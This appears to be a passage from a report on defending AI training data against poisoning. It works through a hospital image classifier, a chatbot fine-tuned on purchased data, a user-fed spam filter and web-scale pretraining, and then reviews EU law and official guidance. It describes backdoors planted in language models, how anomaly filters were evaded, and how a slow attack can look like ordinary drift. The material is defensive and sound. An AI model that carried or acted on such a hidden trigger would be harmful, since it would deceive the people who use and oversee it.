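No experiment seems to have tested this remedy directly against poisoning, though the reasoning behind it is sound. The remedy can protect only the rare cases someone has thought of. Feldman's rare kinds need not match any category a person would recognise, and there may be too many memorised examples to check. For ImageNet, 32% of the training set is about 410,000 pictures, which would take one person more than 1,100 hours to check at ten seconds each.

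The evidence for pretrained features is stronger. They can make a rare case less isolated, because a network that already recognises tissue and bone has less to learn from 20 scans. The private X-ray models are one example. Another is Levine and Feizi's version of partition and vote in which all the models share features learned from the whole sample. It was far more accurate on CIFAR-10 than their general method, though it protects only against changed labels.

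*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes a defence that cleans the training pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. When the developer adapted a pretrained network, the defence made the attack completely ineffective and lowered accuracy by only 0.5%. However, the guarantee covers only very small changes, not a visible sticker or a wrong label. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the limit is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.1.

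None of these results covers poison in the pretraining data. A hospital that relies on pretrained features avoids much of the loss of accuracy but has to trust whoever trained the original network.

Strong augmentation has the weakest support as a way to protect rare cases. Even if it weakens attacks without reducing average accuracy, as Borgnia and colleagues claim, accuracy can still fall for a small group. Cropping and mirroring 20 scans also gives the model only more views of the same 20 patients. When models vote, all the altered copies of a scan have to stay with the same model, because otherwise one poisoned scan could influence several votes. Augmentation therefore can't increase the number of models trained on examples of the disease.

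## What a project should apply

No defence stops every attack, and most take computing time or staff time, or reduce accuracy on rare cases. A project therefore has to choose its defences, mainly according to who can add or change data in its sample. A hospital that labels 10,000 of its own scans can run checks that would be impractical for a company collecting trillions of words from the web.

### The order of work

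The following order suits most projects:

1. List everyone who can write into the sample, and note whether they can change the examples, the labels or the training program.
2. Rank the harms by how badly they would hurt people and how many of the listed writers could cause them.
3. Set aside a trusted holdout and store it where those writers can't change it.
4. Freeze each version of the sample, hash every file and sign the list of hashes.
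5. Limit how much any one source can contribute.
6. Screen the examples and send the doubtful ones to a person.
7. Choose a learning method, comparing accuracy on rare cases as well as on average.
8. Plant harmless examples in a copy of the sample to see whether the checks catch them.
9. Keep a clean version of the sample and the model to return to.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Without a holdout, nobody can measure how screening affects the model. A team that screens its sample before freezing it can't go back to see what it removed.

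### A hospital image classifier

The hospital in the earlier example has 10,000 scans, 20 of which show a rare disease. Suppose 8,000 scans came from its own scanners and 2,000 from a partner clinic, six radiologists labelled equal shares, and the developer starts from a public image network. According to *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI that agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, poisoning such a system would take significant effort. But ANSSI considers this kind of attack particularly dangerous when a system sorts medical images.

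Only a few groups can change the training sample. The radiologists can change labels, the clinic can change its own scans, and the archive's administrators and the developer's engineers can change both labels and scans. Whoever made the public network can't change the sample but could have put a backdoor in the network. Strangers can't change the sample, so the hospital can ignore cheap attacks on the scans, such as buying lapsed web addresses.

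The worst harm is probably a model that misses a treatable disease in one patient after another. Deliberately false labels could cause this, but honest mistakes are a more likely cause. A backdoor that needs an added mark is less of a concern, because someone would have to put the mark on a patient's scan later, and a person with that access could swap the scan instead. A mark that is already there is more worrying. If the clinic's machine prints its name in the corner of every scan, the model could learn to associate the name with a diagnosis even without an attacker, so the developer should crop it out.

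For the holdout, the hospital could set aside 1,000 ordinary scans, keeping each patient's scans on the same side of the split. Two doctors who did not originally label the scans would read each one. At two minutes per reading, the readings would take about 67 hours in total.

The rare disease is harder to test. If the hospital held back ten of the 20 scans, it would halve the training examples of the disease and still have too few cases for a reliable test. A model that misses 26% of such patients would get all ten right about 5% of the time. It would be better to train on all 20 and ask other hospitals for confirmed cases to test on. If none are available, the developer should tell the doctors that nobody knows how well the model detects this disease.

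Freezing and hashing 10,000 files takes almost no effort. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommend digitally signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. They also advise checking the database's certificate before every training run and stopping the run if the check fails. The hospital's permanent log should hold hashes instead of scans, so that the hospital can still delete a patient's scan. CNIL recommends storing health data apart from other data, with separate encryption and accounts, but warns that the separation must not make the sensitive files easier to find.

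A cap on each source would waste scans here. The hospital can instead limit its radiologists by assigning scans at random, so that none of them chooses which patients to label. A second radiologist then rereads a random tenth of the 9,000 training scans, which takes 30 hours. If someone has falsified 30 labels, there is about a 96% chance that at least one is in that tenth.

Rereading the 20 disease scans is also worthwhile, but it can't reveal a disease scan that someone labelled healthy, because that scan is among the other 8,980. To help find such errors, a program can compare each label with the eventual diagnosis in the patient's records and list the disagreements for a doctor.

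For the screening, the developer can calculate spectral scores within each diagnosis and have a doctor look at the 200 scans with the highest scores, which takes about seven hours. The program shouldn't delete anything itself, because the rare disease scans may well be among the 200. In all, these checks take a little over 100 hours of doctors' time, which seems reasonable for a system that will help diagnose thousands of people.

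The learning method can add some protection against a dishonest radiologist. The developer could keep the public network's features fixed and train 48 small classifiers on them, eight on each radiologist's labels alone. All 48 would also train on the 20 disease scans, once a second doctor has checked them. A radiologist who falsified every label would control only eight votes. If 42 classifiers vote for one diagnosis and six for another, such an attack could at worst change the result to 34 to 14. This does not protect against the clinic, whose scans reach every classifier. The developer should use the vote only if it is about as accurate as a single model on the holdout and on the rare disease.

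A trimmed loss and a general certificate against altered scans are poor choices here because they handle rare cases badly. Differential privacy may be worth having to protect patients' privacy, but not as a defence against poisoning.

### Testing the hospital's checks with planted examples

To test these checks, someone outside the team changes the labels of 30 scans in a copy of the sample. They add a small grey square to 30 more and mislabel those too. The team then runs its usual checks without knowing which scans have changed.

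If the checks catch 24 of the 30 marked scans, the developer trains a throwaway model on the remaining sample, which includes the other six. The developer then adds the square to holdout scans and measures the attack success rate. This rate should be compared with the rate for a model trained on the unaltered sample, since the square might confuse any model a little. If the two rates are the same, six marked scans were too few to plant this backdoor.

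A perfect score does not show that the checks catch every such scan, because checks that catch only 90% of them would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The test also covers only the kinds of poison planted, so whoever chooses them should include some that the checks were not designed for, such as altered scans with correct labels. The team should also count the clean scans it flagged. Afterwards it deletes the copy and the throwaway model, and uses the hashes to confirm that none of the altered scans are in the real sample.

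The hospital should keep several old versions of the sample and the model, because poison that goes unnoticed for a year will also be in last month's version. ANSSI recommends planning for work without the AI system. Here, that means radiologists can keep reading scans unaided while the developer retrains the model. CNIL suggests a rollback plan that also covers how to inform the people affected and the authorities.

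Some risks remain. A backdoor in the public network would survive all the checks on the scans, and an engineer who can change both the sample and the log could defeat most of those checks. Federated training with other hospitals would add another risk. CNIL's *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024) warns that a malicious participant could carry out a poisoning attack.

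### Fine-tuning on third-party data

Suppose a software company buys 20,000 example conversations from three suppliers to fine-tune a chatbot. Any of the three could hide a backdoor in its share, since fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to create one in the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Reading all 20,000 conversations at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours, which is affordable for many products. A reader would notice odd phrases and harmful answers. Rewriting the examples with another model costs less, and it weakened visible triggers in Halloran and Bhatt's experiments. The company should keep the originals and compare a few hundred of them with the rewritten versions to check whether the rewriting removed facts the chatbot needs.

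The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised data. This is weak protection because the certificate covers only what is known, so a supplier that never checked can sign it honestly. Asking who wrote each conversation is more useful. The buyer can then limit the number of conversations from each writer and, if one writer proves dishonest, remove that person's work without discarding everything from that supplier.

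Planted examples take little work to use here. The company could add 100 conversations in which an invented word makes the chatbot end its answer with the name of a colour, run its checks, and fine-tune a test copy. It could then use the same copy to test whether a scanner for finished models can find the word. If the scanner misses a trigger that the company planted itself, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

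Partition and vote is impractical for most chatbots because it makes answers too slow or too expensive. The main remaining risks are a supplier who anticipates the rewriting and a backdoor in the model the company started from. A company that can't get any assurance about that model's training data should be cautious about using it, as the NSA guidance also advises.

### A system that keeps learning from its users

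Relative to its size, a spam filter that learns from clicks on a "not spam" button lets the most people add to its training data, because anyone can open an account.

The most useful change is to stop the filter learning continuously. Vallet notes that such a system can be seen as a succession of development and production phases, and a developer can separate these phases in practice. The system collects a week of feedback, then the developer freezes and screens it, trains a candidate filter, and tests the candidate on the holdout before releasing it. The filter then adapts somewhat more slowly to new spam. A developer can measure this effect by replaying last year's mail with daily, weekly and monthly updates, and choose the slowest schedule that works nearly as well.

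Caps are more useful here than in the hospital, because honest users rarely click the button hundreds of times a week. New accounts should carry little weight until they have a history, or an attacker will open more of them. The NSA guidance says that user feedback needs the same security standards as other training data, and that developers should verify and validate the model each time they add feedback.

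Its advice on recognising an attack is less reliable. According to the guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be ordinary drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. That may be true on average, but a patient attacker can imitate drift. Suppose the developer rejects any update that lowers accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points compared with the week before. An attacker who lowers it by 0.2 points a week will never trigger the alarm, and after 20 weeks the filter will be four points less accurate. The developer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed version from several months ago. Since legitimate mail changes too, the holdout needs a few hundred newly checked messages every month.

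Reading all the feedback is impractical. Getting a useful certificate is also impractical, because a certificate covers a fixed number of poisoned examples and attackers can send more each week for as long as the old feedback stays in the sample. Most of the remaining risk comes from narrow attacks that the holdout can't reveal, such as one that hides a single competitor's mail.

### Pretraining on web text

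Anyone who can publish a web page can try to write into a pretraining corpus, so the first step identifies categories of people rather than individuals. The developer can still rank the harms. A backdoor that makes an agent run commands deserves more attention than one that makes a model produce random text, although the second is easier to test.

Deduplication and quality filtering are worth doing for ordinary accuracy, whether or not they stop poison. Limiting how much data comes from each website or owner is easy. It is also easy to record every document's address and collection date and hash it on arrival, so that the developer can later find everything from a bad source. For encyclopedia snapshots, the NSA guidance suggests that publishers randomise the order in which they copy articles, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. Both make it harder to time a false edit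 so that it appears in the snapshot.

For general web crawls, the guidance recommends relying on consensus. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also removes material that only one site publishes, which often includes rare cases. As a compromise, a project could require agreement only on subjects where a false claim could do serious harm, such as drug doses, and have people check the specialist sources that would otherwise be excluded.

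At this scale, it is impractical to retrain a model to test each document, or to train hundreds of models and have them vote. Planting harmless triggers in a real training run is more practical, and it tests the filters as well as the finished model. A smaller company can't do this, and the guidance advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

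Even careful developers can't rule out that the corpus contains a few hundred documents with a rare trigger, so they should limit what the finished system may do without a person's approval. If an agent has to ask before it runs a downloaded program, a backdoor that issues the command does much less damage.

### Binding duties in the European Union

If the hospital is in the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to secure any sample that contains personal data. The security must suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. CNIL reads this as covering the development of AI systems, including fine-tuning, and expects both a conventional security analysis and one specific to AI. It describes its own list of measures as indicative, so the organisation responsible for the data has to decide which ones its risks require.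 The hospital must therefore secure the scans, but the law doesn't require any particular check for poison. The duty doesn't apply to a sample with no personal data, such as photographs of empty roads.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act adds data-quality duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk. As amended in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, it requires providers to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article does not mention poisoning. The duty presumably covers some poison anyway, because a deliberately false label is still an error, but the article sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no test.

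Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, names data poisoning and requires measures against it where appropriate, but doesn't specify which. Such measures can conflict with the requirement for representative data. If a hospital deleted every unusual scan, its training sample might be harder to poison but would also be less representative. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, says that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. On that reading, a provider could probably count safeguards outside the model, such as a doctor's review of each result.

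Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. A diagnostic classifier that counts as a medical device would probably be in the Annex I group.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 that never had to satisfy Article 15. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

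Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Act's list of supplied items doesn't name training data, so a company that buys training examples should address their origin in the contract.

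Late standards were one reason for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the extra time lets the EU's standardisation committee publish standards on how providers can comply. Until then, providers have a goal under Article 15(5) but no official method for reaching it. Some may never need the standards for cybersecurity, because a high-risk system that is also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law.

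### Official advice

The joint guidance of May 2025 is not binding. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped to write it, and its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), says only that federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance. ANSSI's analysis is also advice.

Most of the guidance's ten general steps are ordinary data security, such as access control, encryption and secure deletion. These are sensible, but encryption mainly keeps data secret and does nothing about data that was poisoned before it was encrypted. The advice on hashes, signatures and records of origin is more relevant to poisoning and is consistent with what Carlini and colleagues found about image datasets.

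The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' experiments, published five months later, suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on this against a rare trigger.

Two other suggestions need conditions that the guidance doesn't state. It recommends anomaly detection to remove suspicious examples, but Koh and colleagues' attacks evaded five such filters at once. It also recommends combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. That works if the models learn from different examples, but models trained on the same poisoned sample will probably all learn the same backdoor.

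The guidance calls web-scale filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and acknowledges that prescribing precise methods for it is impractical.

### What developers disclose

The same guidance says that providers of foundation models, the large models that others build on, should ideally attest to their filtering methods and give evidence such as test results. Developers' published research doesn't necessarily meet that standard. Anthropic's announcement of the 250-document experiment describes an attack, and Microsoft's account of its scanner describes a way to examine finished models. Neither reports what share of planted documents gets past the company's checks on its own training text.

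Some developers of open models disclose more about their data, such as those of K2-V2 and Olmo 3, who have published how they removed duplicates or mixed sources. This helps outsiders judge the quality of the sample, but removing duplicates does not test for poison, and a carefully mixed corpus can still contain 250 poisoned documents.

A developer that says nothing about its defences may still have good ones, and it has a reason to keep them secret, since the attackers who beat Koh and colleagues' filters knew how the filters worked. But it could publish results without revealing its filter's rules. A customer choosing a model would learn a lot from four figures: how many examples the developer planted to test its checks, what share the checks caught, how much clean data they removed, and how often the planted behaviour still appeared after post-training.
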